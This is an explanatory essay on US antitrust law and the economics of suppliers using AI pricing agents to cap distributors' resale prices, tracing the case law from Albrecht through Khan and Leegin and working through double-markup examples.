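# Maximum resale prices set by AI pricing agents: should the rule of reason govern them?

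## Price caps, pricing agents and the two legal tests

A maximum resale price, or price cap, is the most a supplier allows its distributors to charge their customers. Distributors buy the supplier's goods and resell them, so they normally choose the final price themselves. US courts have judged price caps case by case since 1997, when the Supreme Court decided *State Oil v. Khan*, a dispute between a fuel supplier and one of its gas stations. Suppliers can now let software set the cap, and lawyers and economists disagree about whether the 1997 standard still works when they do.

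A hypothetical fuel wholesaler supplies two hundred independent gas stations. Several times a day, its software uses prices at competing stations, the cost of the next truckload and the day's sales to set a maximum price for each station. The owner can charge less but not more, because the pumps reject any higher price. Motorists may well gain, since the ceiling stops a station on a lonely stretch of highway from charging whatever it likes. But if every station charges exactly the ceiling, or if a rival wholesaler's stations get their ceilings from the same software, the caps might have the same effect as a price-fixing agreement. Fuel retailers can already buy most of the technology in this example.

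### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would cover most of commerce. The Supreme Court therefore read the statute early on to reach only unreasonable restraints, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software. A plaintiff must prove that at least two separate parties made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

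Under the *Colgate* doctrine, from a 1919 Supreme Court case, a supplier may announce a resale price and stop dealing with anyone who ignores it, so long as it makes no agreement with them. *Resale Price Maintenance and the Digital Age* (Foley, 2024), a summary of an American Bar Association panel, describes the doctrine as protecting minimum prices. It probably protects a cap applied through software less, because a station that signs the supplier's terms and connects its pumps to the supplier's system has done more than hear an announcement. In *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016), the federal trial judge Jed Rakoff similarly held that a passenger had adequately alleged an agreement between each driver and Travis Kalanick, chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, because the drivers had all agreed to charge the fares that Uber's algorithm produced.

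A vertical agreement is between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a refiner and a gas station that agree on what the station will charge. A horizontal agreement is between competitors, such as two stations on the same corner that promise not to undercut each other.

Horizontal price-fixing falls under the per se rule, which makes some agreements illegal without proof of their effect on the market. The parties cannot defend the agreement by showing that their prices were fair. The rule also applies when software carries out the agreement. In one US case, sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code to make their pricing software follow the agreement. Competition authorities treat such a scheme like any other price-fixing agreement, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note written for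 a meeting of competition officials.

Courts judge most other restraints, including price caps, under the rule of reason, a case-by-case review that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff goes first and, as Rakoff set out the test, must define a plausible market, based on what buyers would accept as a substitute, and show an adverse effect on competition in that market as a whole. If a motorist sued the wholesaler above, the motorist would have to establish whether the market is a highway exit, a town or a state. The motorist would normally then have to show that the wholesaler has market power there, meaning that it can keep prices above the competitive level without losing too many sales. The motorist would also need evidence that the ceilings raised prices or cut the gallons sold. The wholesaler would reply that its ceilings lowered prices. Each step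 takes data and expert economists, and Foley reports that challengers of resale price agreements face a high burden under federal law.

### Recommending, capping and setting prices

A pricing agent is software that recommends, caps or sets prices with little or no human decision on each price. A station owner can ignore a recommended price and can charge any price up to a cap, but has no say over a price the agent sets.

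Only capping produces a maximum resale price in the strict sense, but the categories overlap. Uber's contract let drivers charge less than the algorithm's fare, which formally made every fare a maximum. According to the passenger, however, the app gave drivers no way to charge less, so the cap worked as a fixed price. Rakoff assumed for his ruling that drivers had no practical way to depart from the fare, and Kalanick's lawyers accepted that the contractual right to charge less made no difference to their motion.

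A recommended price can become binding in practice in much the same way. The acceptance rate, the share of an agent's recommended prices that sellers actually charge, is a rough measure of this. In the Atlantic City case before the Third Circuit, hotel guests alleged a rate of 90%. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, draws the legal line between tools that only recommend prices and arrangements that delegate pricing or constrain the user's freedom to price. A cap constrains that freedom, but the cases behind the advice concern software vendors, not suppliers.

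Whether people can overrule a pricing algorithm affects their willingness to use it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants play rival firms in a laboratory pricing game. One hundred set prices unaided, one hundred could adopt an algorithm whose suggestions they could overrule in every round, and one hundred could adopt the same algorithm only if it set every price until that game ended. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% and was significantly higher where participants could overrule the algorithm. Unlike these participants, who chose whether to adopt the algorithm, a distributor may have to accept a supplier's agent as a condition of supply. The experiment also did not include an agent that only caps prices.

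### Whose prices the agent manages

In the simplest arrangement, one supplier runs a pricing agent for its own dealers. Every agreement is then vertical, between the supplier and a dealer. The dealers may compete, but they have made no agreement with one another. Keller (2017), writing for the fuel-pricing software vendor PriceAdvantage, announced a similar arrangement, in which the wholesaler Mountain Express would use the software to price fuel at 70 commission sites. At a commission site, though, the wholesaler typically keeps ownership of the fuel and pays the operator to sell it, so there is no resale price to cap.

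Choosing the test is harder when the supplier also competes with the dealers whose prices it caps, as a refiner does when it runs its own stations near independent ones. A plaintiff could then call the same contract horizontal. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument in August 2026 in *Quadvest v. San Jacinto River Authority*, a dispute over water supply. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the court held that firms that may be rivals in one market can still deal vertically as supplier and customer, and that the per se rule does not then apply. The case did not involve pricing software, so applying it to a refiner with its own stations would extend it.

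A shared pricing agent serves competing sellers or competing suppliers. Two fuel wholesalers might buy the same vendor's software and let it cap prices at the stations they each supply. Each wholesaler's contract with the vendor is vertical, but the same software now sets price caps at stations all over town. Antitrust lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, the competitors as the spokes, and any agreement among the competitors as the rim. If there is a rim, the arrangement is a hub-and-spoke conspiracy and the per se rule can apply; otherwise, there are only separate vertical agreements. The OECD reports a similar concern in Canada, where the Competition Bureau opened an investigation in 2024 into whether the pricing guidance that a data company sells to fuel retailers harms competition between gas stations.

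### From the data to the pump

The OECD lists prices, volumes, inventory and customers' responsiveness to price as typical inputs to pricing software, which uses them to forecast demand. Software for fuel retailers also uses local competitors' posted prices and the wholesale cost of replacing the fuel in the tank. Private data are the contentious input. The hotel guests alleged that the Atlantic City software drew continuously on each hotel's unpublished rates and occupancy, and processed them along with the same data from its competitors. A supplier's agent connected to its dealers' tills would hold comparable information on every dealer, including those that compete with one another.

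The agent then looks for the price that best serves its objective. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) defines algorithmic pricing as software choosing prices to maximise the seller's profit. A learning agent repeatedly picks a price, observes the profit and adjusts. It sees the profit only at the price it tried, so it sometimes has to experiment with prices that may turn out worse. Many vendors do not claim that their tools learn. Normann and colleagues cite a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms are self-learning.

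The effect of a supplier's pricing agent depends heavily on whose profit it maximises. If the wholesale price is fixed, a fuel wholesaler earns more only when the station sells more gallons, so it wants a low pump price. Suppose the wholesaler buys fuel at $2.60 a gallon and sells it to the station at $2.90, and the station can sell 4,000 gallons a day at $3.30 or 5,000 at $3.20. The station prefers $3.30, which earns it $1,600 a day instead of $1,500. The wholesaler prefers $3.20, which earns it $1,500 instead of $1,200. An agent that maximises the wholesaler's profit will therefore cap the pump price at $3.20 or below, and motorists pay less. The cap reduces a double markup, the extra-high price that results when a supplier and a distributor with market power each add their own margin. The agent has less reason to keep caps low if the wholesaler instead takes a percentage of the pump price,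 or if a vendor designs the agent to maximise the joint profit of all the stations it serves.

OPIS, a fuel-price data company, describes a product that streams competitors' prices to the station and proposes a new price, which the user can approve or let take effect automatically. The site controller, the computer that runs the station's equipment, then changes the price at the till, on the pumps and on the sign. PriceAdvantage advertises software that sends any price change within the client's business rules to the same three places and receives confirmation. A supplier's maximum price would be one of the business rules in such a system.

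The party that writes the pricing rules also decides who can override them. In the Atlantic City case, both sides agree that the hotels keep final authority over their rates. The guests allege, however, that the vendor, Cendyn, uploads its recommendations into each hotel's system automatically, requires an override reserved for "need and extreme circumstances" to change them, and scores each hotel on how often it departs from them. A hard cap needs no scoring because the pumps will not accept a higher price. Where the cap is only a figure in a contract, the supplier has to detect breaches and punish them. Foley recounts how the Portuguese brewer Super Bock withheld discounts or deliveries from distributors who strayed from its recommended prices, for which it was fined €24 million. Software speeds up detection. According to the OECD, the European Commission found in four decisions on consumer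 electronics that manufacturers had used algorithms to track online resale prices and intervene quickly. Those manufacturers wanted to keep prices up, but the same monitoring would catch a dealer who charges more than a cap allows.

### How far the software has spread, and what courts have decided

Firms rarely disclose how they set prices, so researchers at the Federal Reserve count job advertisements to measure the use of AI pricing. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, find that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt it. Avaradi, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, find that the share of US pricing jobs calling for AI skills rose from 0.12% in 2010 to about 3% in 2025, and that these jobs had spread to sectors such as transportation and health care. A gas station owner who subscribes to a vendor's pricing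 service posts no such advertisement, so the measure probably misses a lot of use. It also cannot distinguish firms that price their own goods from suppliers that cap their resellers' prices. The second practice does exist in some form. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, mentions in its *Comments to Competition Bureau of Canada Regarding Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2025) systems that enforce resale price maintenance, a supplier's control of resale prices, across retailers.

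No US court appears to have ruled on a supplier whose pricing agent caps what independent distributors charge. In 2025, the OECD knew of no European case directly about a vertical agreement with a price-setting algorithm. The nearest US disputes involve ride-hailing. Rakoff let both a horizontal and a vertical claim against Kalanick proceed, but he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. He also noted that Uber sells nothing to its drivers for resale, so his reasoning does not directly apply to a fuel wholesaler. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber then wanted to join the case as a defendant to force it into arbitration. Drivers in California later sued Uber and Lyft, calling the companies' control of fares vertical price-fixing in a complaint available on Docket Alarm. They dropped the suit after a court sent them to arbitration, according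 to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in California Drop Wage Price-Fixing Suit* (2024). Arbitrators' decisions set no precedent, and a supplier can put an arbitration clause in a distributor's contract as easily as a platform can in a driver's, which may be one reason there are so few rulings.

Commentators, enforcers and legislators have divided into three camps. Defenders of the 1997 standard hold that it makes no difference whether a manager or a program calculates a cap, and that case-by-case review can identify the harmful ones. Others argue that when competitors rely on a shared pricing agent, courts should treat the arrangement as price-fixing and condemn it without proof of its effect on the market. A third camp wants specific rules for the software, such as the law California passed in 2025, which forbids users and distributors of a common pricing algorithm from coercing others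 into adopting its prices.

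## How the Supreme Court moved price caps to case-by-case review

The Supreme Court made price caps illegal per se in *Albrecht v. Herald Co.* (1968), siding with a newspaper carrier whose publisher would not let him raise his prices. That rule stood for 29 years, until *Khan*.

### A paper route in St. Louis

The Herald Company sold its morning newspaper, the *Globe-Democrat*, wholesale to independent carriers who delivered it to homes on 172 routes. Each carrier had an exclusive route as long as he charged no more than the advertised price. In 1961, Albrecht, the carrier on Route 99, began charging ten cents a month more. The publisher objected more than once, and in May 1964 it wrote to his customers offering to deliver the paper itself at the lower price and hired a firm to canvass them by telephone and door to door. About 300 of his 1,200 customers switched. The publisher passed them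 to another carrier, George Kroner, who understood that he might have to give them back if Albrecht lowered his price. When Albrecht sued, the publisher ended his contract and he had to sell the route.

A jury found for the publisher, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, found that the publisher's dealings with Kroner and the canvassing firm amounted to the agreement that the Sherman Act requires. He held that fixing a maximum resale price was illegal per se. White worried that a cap replaces the dealer's judgement with the supplier's, which may be wrong, and so limits the dealer's freedom to compete. The supplier might set the cap too low for dealers to offer services that customers want and would pay for. A cap might also steer sales towards a few large or favoured dealers. And if dealers nearly always charge the maximum, which White thought more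 likely the closer the cap came to their own costs, it works like a minimum price. He gave an example from *Kiefer-Stewart*, a 1951 case in which a distiller had set a maximum resale price for liquor. The distiller then used the "fair trade" laws of the time, which let manufacturers set minimum resale prices, to make the same figure the legal minimum.

The lower court had accepted the publisher's cap because each carrier had a monopoly on his route, so subscribers needed protection from overcharging. White rejected this argument. The jury had not been asked whether the exclusive routes were legal, and a year earlier, in *Schwinn*, a case about bicycle distribution, the Court had held that a supplier could not impose exclusive territories on dealers who had bought its goods outright. White reasoned that if the routes were harmful enough to need a price cap, the whole scheme was unlawful.

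Justices John Marshall Harlan and Potter Stewart dissented. Harlan argued that a minimum resale price protects dealers from competing with one another on price, so a minimum that a supplier appears to impose may really be the dealers' own cartel. A supplier that sets a maximum is acting for itself, because it sells more when its dealers take a smaller markup. Harlan added that no dealer has any reason to want a cap on a competing dealer, so caps on many dealers are only separate vertical agreements. His reasoning assumes that the cap lowers prices. If every dealer ends up charging the maximum, dealers may welcome the same cap on their competitors.

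Harlan thought a per se rule made sense only if price caps were always harmful, and that the majority had merely listed harms that might occur in other cases. Stewart thought the publisher had protected households from a local monopolist, and wrote that the decision "stands the Sherman Act on its head".

### How the ban lost its support

The ban had real effects at first. In *The Albrecht Rule after Khan* (1998), economist Roger Blair and law professor John Lopatka trace the later cases. In the 1970s, lower courts held a newspaper publisher liable for capping a dealer's prices, found that General Foods had illegally stopped a distributor from charging national buyers more than the prices General Foods set, and temporarily barred a convenience-store franchisor from terminating a franchisee.

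The Supreme Court weakened the case for the ban in 1977 without mentioning caps in its holding. In *Continental T. V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc.*, a television manufacturer had restricted the locations from which its retailers could sell. The Court overruled *Schwinn* and put such non-price restrictions under the rule of reason, because they can help a brand compete with other brands even as they reduce competition among its own dealers. Suppliers could now lawfully grant exclusive territories in many cases, so White's answer to the publisher no longer worked. More dealers had local monopolies, which gave suppliers a better reason to cap their prices.

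The Court also weakened the rule against price caps in *Atlantic Richfield Co. v. USA Petroleum Co.* (1990). In 1982 the oil company ARCO began encouraging its dealers to match the prices of discount stations. It gave them temporary discounts and cut their costs by ending credit card sales. USA Petroleum, a discount chain that lost business as a result, alleged that ARCO and its dealers had fixed prices at artificially low levels. The Court held that the chain could not recover damages because it had not suffered an antitrust injury, meaning the kind of harm the antitrust laws exist to prevent. Firms normally lose customers to cheaper rivals when they compete. A rival could have a claim only if the prices were predatory, or low enough to threaten competition itself.

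The majority assumed, only for the sake of argument, that the per se rule against caps was correct. White, who had written the 1968 opinion, joined the dissent. The ruling still limits who can challenge a supplier's pricing agent. An independent station that loses business because a wholesaler's software holds down prices at nearby stations has no damages claim unless those prices are predatory. Consumers and dealers under a cap could still sue, but Blair and Lopatka found the Court's reasoning on this point hard to reconcile with the rest of its opinion. If a cap only stops a dealer from charging a monopoly price, the dealer's lost profit is not obviously a harm that antitrust law should repair.

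### Khan's lease

Barkat Khan ran a gas station in DuPage County, Illinois, which he leased from State Oil, a distributor that supplied Union 76 gasoline. He had to buy all his gasoline from State Oil, at its suggested retail price less 3.25 cents a gallon. He could set his own retail price, but he owed State Oil anything he charged above the suggested price, and any discount came out of his 3.25 cents. He could ask State Oil to change the suggested price, but State Oil could refuse.

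The table shows what Khan would have kept at different pump prices if State Oil had suggested $1.00 a gallon, the figure appeals court judge Richard Posner later used to illustrate the contract.

| Khan's pump price | Price he paid State Oil | Excess he owed State Oil | What he kept per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.05 | 96.75¢ | 5¢ | 3.25¢ |
| $1.00 | 96.75¢ | none | 3.25¢ |
| $0.98 | 96.75¢ | none | 1.25¢ |
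| $0.95 | 96.75¢ | none | a loss of 1.75¢ |

About a year after he started, Khan fell behind on the rent and State Oil moved to evict him. A state court appointed a receiver, who ran the station for several months without the pricing terms. An economist hired by Khan examined the accounts and found that the receiver had earned more than 3.25 cents a gallon. According to Khan, the receiver did this by cutting the price of regular gasoline and raising the price of premium. Khan argued that with the same freedom he could have paid his rent.

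This is thin evidence that the cap cost Khan money, and it shows little about competition. It came from one receiver who ran one station for five months, according to the appeals court, or nine, according to the federal government. As Posner pointed out, demand for gasoline, or for the Union 76 brand, might have risen after the receiver took over. He still thought the evidence was enough to keep Khan from losing on the question of injury without a trial, because State Oil had offered none.

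The trial judge had applied the rule of reason and ruled for State Oil because Khan had not shown that the company had market power or that its pricing terms affected competition in any market. In *Khan v. State Oil Company* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed with evident reluctance. State Oil argued that it had not fixed a price, because Khan could charge whatever he wanted. Judge Posner replied that the contract made it "worthless" for Khan to charge more, and that there was no practical difference between forbidding a higher price and confiscating the proceeds. By that reasoning, a supplier's pricing agent also imposes a cap if it lets dealers charge more than its figure but takes back whatever they gain.

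Because Posner had found a cap, he had to apply the per se rule. He called the 1968 decision "unsound when decided" and predicted that the Supreme Court would overrule it, but lower courts may not do that themselves. Judge Kenneth Ripple agreed with the result. He noted that Khan had alleged that State Oil leased or ran other stations around Chicago, but nothing in the record suggested that other dealers were subject to the same pricing terms. Ripple therefore saw one wholesaler, one retailer and no sign of a cartel at either level.

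### The Court's answer to each fear

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a joint brief asking the Supreme Court to abandon the per se rule. They knew of no case since 1968 in which either had spent enforcement resources on a purely vertical cap. On 4 November 1997, the Court unanimously overruled *Albrecht* in *State Oil Co. v. Khan*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor started from the view that antitrust law mainly protects interbrand competition, such as that between Union 76 and Shell, rather than competition between dealers of one brand. She also adopted Posner's explanation that suppliers impose caps to curb the double markup that arises when a dealer has some local monopoly power.

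O'Connor then addressed the 1968 majority's fear that dealers would lose their freedom. She argued that the ban had hurt independent dealers more than caps would, because suppliers that could not cap resale prices had often eliminated the dealers by taking over distribution themselves. The government's brief gave the example of the *Kansas City Star*, which announced that it would end all its contracts with independent carriers and use delivery agents so that it could set a uniform price. Her argument is persuasive for newspapers, where there was litigation to cite, and it also applies to fuel, since a wholesaler could replace its independent dealers with commission sites. But it assumes that a dealer bound by a cap is better off than one whose supplier has replaced him.

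O'Connor also addressed the concern that a cap could be too low for dealers to provide good service. She reasoned that customers who want that service will go elsewhere, so the supplier loses along with the dealer and has little reason to set such a cap. Posner had made a related point, that a supplier who squeezes dealers below a competitive margin will lose them to other suppliers, unless it is a monopsonist, which here means a buyer of reselling services so dominant that dealers have nowhere else to go. Blair and Lopatka acknowledge that a supplier usually sets a cap to suit the average market, so customers in an unusual market may get less service than they would pay for. They think customers as a whole still gain.

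Economic theory does not fully support the Court's confidence that price caps will not undermine dealer service. *Applying the rule of reason to maximum resale price fixing* (2000) models a supplier and a dealer that each have a monopoly, where the dealer provides a service that the contract cannot specify. When the supplier imposes a cap, it also raises its wholesale price. The cap lowers the final price but weakens service, so sales and welfare can rise or fall, which supports case-by-case review. Pricing software might help by letting a supplier set a different cap for each station instead of relying on averages, but it would not help if its data omit things like clean restrooms or a helpful attendant.

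O'Connor doubted that a supplier would profit from limiting sales to large or favoured dealers, because excluding the others would shrink its own market. She added that a cap that drove out inefficient dealers would not necessarily harm competition or customers. The government argued that since 1977 a supplier could openly sell through a few large dealers, subject to the rule of reason, so it made little sense to ban caps outright on the ground that they might indirectly have the same result.

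O'Connor conceded that a maximum price could mask a minimum one, but she answered that courts could recognise and punish such conduct under the rule of reason, and noted that minimum price-fixing was still illegal per se. The government argued that when dealers charge the maximum because it is close to their costs, those costs, rather than the cap, stop them from cutting prices. That is right for a dealer with a margin of a cent or two. It does not explain why dealers with room to cut prices would all charge the maximum, which is what worries critics of shared pricing agents.

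### What the Court left open

Khan's lawyers argued that the Court should keep the ban unless expert testimony showed that it had distorted the market. O'Connor replied that the 1968 majority had relied only on hypothetical effects, and that its predictions had not come true. Her criticism was fair, but her own opinion also rested mostly on economic argument, and neither decision drew on a study of what caps had done to prices across a market. O'Connor also acknowledged that dealers with enough market power to exploit may be uncommon, which limits how often the main benefit of a cap will arise.

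When the Court overruled the ban, it put caps under the rule of reason, predicting that the rule "will effectively identify" the harmful ones. It said expressly that it was not making all caps lawful. The government had also opposed automatic legality. It expected the change to bring new experience with a variety of caps, and observed that firms can be creative in avoiding competition as well as in competing. Blair and Lopatka favored automatic legality. They complained that the Court gave no guidance on how to judge whether a cap is reasonable, and thought the inquiry a waste of effort if caps predictably do no harm. Worse, in their view, judges make mistakes, so the risk of liability could deter suppliers from using caps that help customers.

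Their complaint about guidance weakens the Court's prediction whichever side is right about caps. O'Connor cited scholarship on how to recognise a disguised minimum price but set out no test of her own. She was also writing about a purely vertical arrangement with one supplier and, on the record before the courts, one dealer. Horizontal agreements on maximum prices stayed illegal per se under *Maricopa*, a 1982 case about doctors' fees. The holding in *Khan* covers a wholesaler whose software caps prices at two hundred competing stations if its agreements are all vertical, but the Court did not have to consider how those caps might interact.

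In the opinion, O'Connor justified overruling a precedent by arguing that antitrust law has to adapt to changed circumstances and accumulated experience. A court convinced that caps set by pricing agents work differently from the cap in Khan's lease could use the same argument to adopt a different rule for them.

### Khan loses anyway

The Supreme Court sent the case back for the Seventh Circuit to decide whether Khan was owed damages under the new test. Khan had little chance, because the appeals court had noted in 1996 that he would lose under the rule of reason. He did not argue the rule of reason in his new brief, and in its second ruling in *Khan v. State Oil Company*, on 5 May 1998, the Seventh Circuit held that he had waived the argument.

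Khan tried to bring his case within the per se rule against minimum prices. He said he had to buy from State Oil at only 3.25 cents below the suggested price, so he could not afford to charge less than that price, and he could not make up the loss by charging more for another grade. He argued that the maximum price was therefore also a minimum. Posner rejected this argument because a supplier may charge its dealers whatever it likes, and a high wholesale price does not become price-fixing because the dealer would prefer a lower one. If Khan had wanted to sell gasoline with a suggested price of a dollar for 50 cents, his argument would have required State Oil to supply it for 46.75 cents. Posner also rejected the point about other grades, because any capped dealer could claim that it would have used extra profit on one product to cut the price of another, which would turn every maximum price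 into a minimum.

Posner then considered whether having to buy only from State Oil changed the result. He thought it did not, because nothing suggested that gasoline suppliers were colluding, and without collusion a dealer who wanted to charge less could look for a supplier with the same aim. His reasoning would be weaker if competing suppliers had all let the same pricing agent set their price caps. The court ordered judgment for State Oil in 1998. Khan's lease never went to a rule-of-reason trial, so the leading case on price caps did not test the Supreme Court's prediction that the rule of reason would identify harmful caps.

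### How Leegin changed the backstop

O'Connor relied on a 1911 rule when she wrote that disguised minimum prices "remain illegal per se". The Supreme Court had condemned minimum resale prices that year in *Dr. Miles*, a case about patent medicines. It abandoned the rule in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). Leegin made Brighton belts and accessories and refused to supply shops that sold them below its suggested prices. It cut off a Texas shop, Kay's Kloset, for marking the whole line down by 20%. A jury awarded the shop's owner $1.2 million, which the judge tripled, as the law provides.

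The Supreme Court overruled *Dr. Miles* by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a per se rule fits only practices that nearly always reduce competition, and that a minimum price can encourage shops to invest in service and promotion, which helps a brand compete with other brands. He accepted that minimum prices can also help manufacturers or retailers run a cartel. He told courts to consider how many manufacturers use the practice, whether the manufacturer or the retailers started it, and how much market power the manufacturer has.

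The 2007 decision was about minimum prices, but it also removed a safeguard from the law on maximum prices. Suppose a plaintiff proves that a fuel wholesaler and its stations agreed to treat the ceiling as the actual price. Before the decision, the per se rule would have applied. Under federal law today, the plaintiff must also prove harm under the rule of reason because the agreement is vertical. (State antitrust law can be stricter.) The per se rule now applies only if the plaintiff proves a horizontal agreement, for instance among the stations or between rival wholesalers. Khan's last argument would therefore no longer help him, even if a court accepted that his ceiling was in effect a minimum price.

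Kennedy's factors can help a court examine a suspicious cap, although applying them to ceilings set by software extends them. A single wholesaler that caps prices on its own initiative in a town with many brands should cause little concern. If most wholesalers in the area cap prices in the same way, or if the stations asked for the caps, a court has more reason to suspect that the ceilings are keeping prices up.

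### Price-cap claims since 1997

It is unclear whether any plaintiff has since won a case against a purely vertical cap, and no such win is well known. The 2016 ruling on Uber's fares only let the passenger's claim go ahead.

Successful cases are likely to be rare even if some caps are harmful. Competitors cannot recover damages for prices that are merely low. Customers who see a lower price have nothing to complain about, and those who pay a maximum price that has become a minimum may not know that it exists. A capped dealer has the strongest motive to sue, but its usual grievance is that it wanted to charge more, and it has to prove harm across a whole market with the resources of a small business. The government had shown little interest in vertical caps even when they were automatically illegal. The shortage of wins is therefore weak evidence that caps are harmless, because harmful caps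 could be common even if hardly anyone could afford to prove it.

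## The case for keeping the 1997 standard

The case for the rule of reason rests mostly on economics because few plaintiffs have challenged price caps in court. A supplier with a fixed wholesale price earns more when its dealers charge less, so defenders of the 1997 standard expect such a supplier to use a cap to lower prices, whether a contract clause or a pricing agent sets it.

### The double markup in numbers

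Suppose a supplier sells through one dealer who has no competitors nearby. At a retail price of P, customers buy Q = 100 − P units. Each unit costs the supplier $20, and the dealer's only cost is the wholesale price, W.

The dealer chooses P to maximise its own profit, (P − W)(100 − P). Its best price is halfway between W and $100, the price at which nobody buys, so it sells (100 − W)/2 units. The supplier can predict this, so it chooses W to maximise (W − 20)(100 − W)/2, which gives a wholesale price of $60. The dealer then charges $80 and sells 20 units. The supplier earns $40 per unit and the dealer earns $20.

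Neither firm considers how much profit its markup takes from the other. A single firm that made and sold the product would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600, which is $400 more than the two firms' combined profit when they set prices separately. The supplier can get the same result by cutting the wholesale price to $50 and capping the retail price at $60. The cap binds because the dealer would otherwise charge $75.

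| | No cap | Cap of $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $60 | $50 |
| Retail price | $80 | $60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Supplier's profit | $800 | $1,200 |
| Dealer's profit | $400 | $400 |
| Customers' gain | $200 | $800 |

The last row is the difference between the most customers would have paid and what they paid. With a $60 cap, any wholesale price between $40 and $50 leaves both firms better off than they would be without the cap. But the supplier need not choose from that range. If it kept the wholesale price at $60 and capped the retail price at $70, it would also earn $1,200, while the dealer would earn only $300. A dealer like Khan can therefore have a real grievance about a cap that helps customers. Customers still pay a monopoly price, because the cap removes only the dealer's markup.

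Economists usually credit this argument to Joseph Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, finds only an informal numerical example in that article and traces the idea to Augustin Cournot, who showed in 1838 that separate monopolists in copper and zinc would overcharge for the ingredients of brass. Spengler's own contribution was to apply the idea to antitrust and argue that mergers between suppliers and their dealers should not be illegal per se. Later work that Linnemer cites shows that voluntary price caps also solve Cournot's problem, so a supplier does not have to buy its dealer.

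The size of the benefit depends on how the firms set prices and how much dealers compete. In Cournot's version, where both firms choose their markups simultaneously, the uncapped price in the example would be about $73 instead of $80. The textbook case described in Slade (2020) also assumes that one monopoly sells to another. If two identical dealers across the road from each other competed the retail price down to the wholesale price, the supplier could get the $60 retail price it wants by charging them $60, and a cap would add nothing. The argument is therefore strongest when a dealer has little nearby competition, as with a station on an isolated stretch of highway.

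### A cap from a contract or a program

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that filed briefs supporting the hotels in the Las Vegas and Atlantic City software cases, argues that automating a lawful practice does not make it unlawful. It borrows a test that Maureen Ohlhausen proposed in 2017 as acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. She suggested asking whether what an algorithm does would be legal if "a guy named Bob" did it.

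ICLE applied the test to software that recommends hotel rates, but it extends easily to a supplier's price caps. If Bob worked for the fuel wholesaler and phoned two hundred stations every morning with the most they could charge that day, a court would judge those caps by the rule of reason under *Khan*. Replacing Bob with a program that sends new caps every few hours would not change the parties or their promises. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly describes algorithmic pricing as new technology that makes an old process more efficient.

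But software can also fail the test. According to *Room Rate Roulette*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's comparison of the two hotel cases, Ohlhausen asked whether Bob could gather every competitor's secret pricing plans and then advise them all on what to charge. If he could not, she said, an algorithm probably could not either. ICLE thought the hotels passed because it read the complaints as not alleging that the vendor used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. A Bob who caps prices only for his employer's own dealers has a good defence under this test. If two rival wholesalers both hired him, gave him their private sales data and let him set the caps at all their stations, he would be close to the conduct Ohlhausen described.

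### What a moving cap can do

A cap printed in a contract goes out of date. If the supplier's cost in the example rose from $20 to $40, the cap that removes the double markup would rise from $60 to $70. If the supplier instead added the whole increase to its wholesale price, making it $70, and left the cap at $60, the dealer would lose $10 on every unit and stop selling. Suppliers solved this problem long before AI. State Oil, for example, tied Khan's wholesale price to a suggested retail price that it could change. An agent can adjust prices this way for each station several times a day. It can also allow a higher price at a station that pays for an attendant, as long as someone supplies the attendant's cost and value to customers.

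An agent can also adjust caps to local demand, which helps some customers and hurts others. Suppose the supplier has a second dealer, also without competitors, in a richer town where customers buy 140 − P units. The table compares three arrangements. In the first, the supplier sets a separate wholesale price for each town. In the other two, the caps maximise the combined profit of the supplier and its dealers.

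| | No caps | One cap for both towns | A cap for each town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the first town | $80 | $70 | $60 |
| Price in the richer town | $110 | $70 | $80 |
| Total units sold | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Combined profit | $3,900 | $5,000 | $5,200 |
| Customers' gain | $650 | $2,900 | $2,600 |

Separate caps are much better for customers than no caps, which supports the defenders' case against a ban. But customers as a group do even better with a single cap, because an agent that has better information about demand can set higher caps where people will pay more. The added benefit of software to customers is therefore clearest when caps are based on costs or service, and doubtful when they are based on willingness to pay.

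No published study appears to have measured how a supplier's changing price caps affect prices. The nearest evidence concerns firms that set prices themselves, and ICLE reviewed much of it in comments to Canada's Competition Bureau in 2025. In one study it cites, Juan Camilo Castillo estimated that, compared with uniform fares, Uber's surge pricing in Houston left riders better off by 3.57% of gross revenue and drivers worse off by 0.98%. Kevin Williams found that on airline routes with a single carrier, changing fares in real time raised output by about 3% but cut consumers' gains by about 6%, because business travellers who booked late paid much more.

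A third study, by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues, bears more directly on who should control the price. On Liftago, a European ride-hailing platform, drivers bid for each trip. The researchers simulated a change to personalised fares set by the platform and found that its profits would triple while riders took 20% fewer trips. Most of the harm to riders came from the platform's control over prices on both sides of the market. A supplier that chooses both the wholesale price and the cap has similar control. That control helps customers in the double-markup example because the dealer is a local monopolist, but Liftago's drivers were already competing.

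### What suppliers would do under a ban

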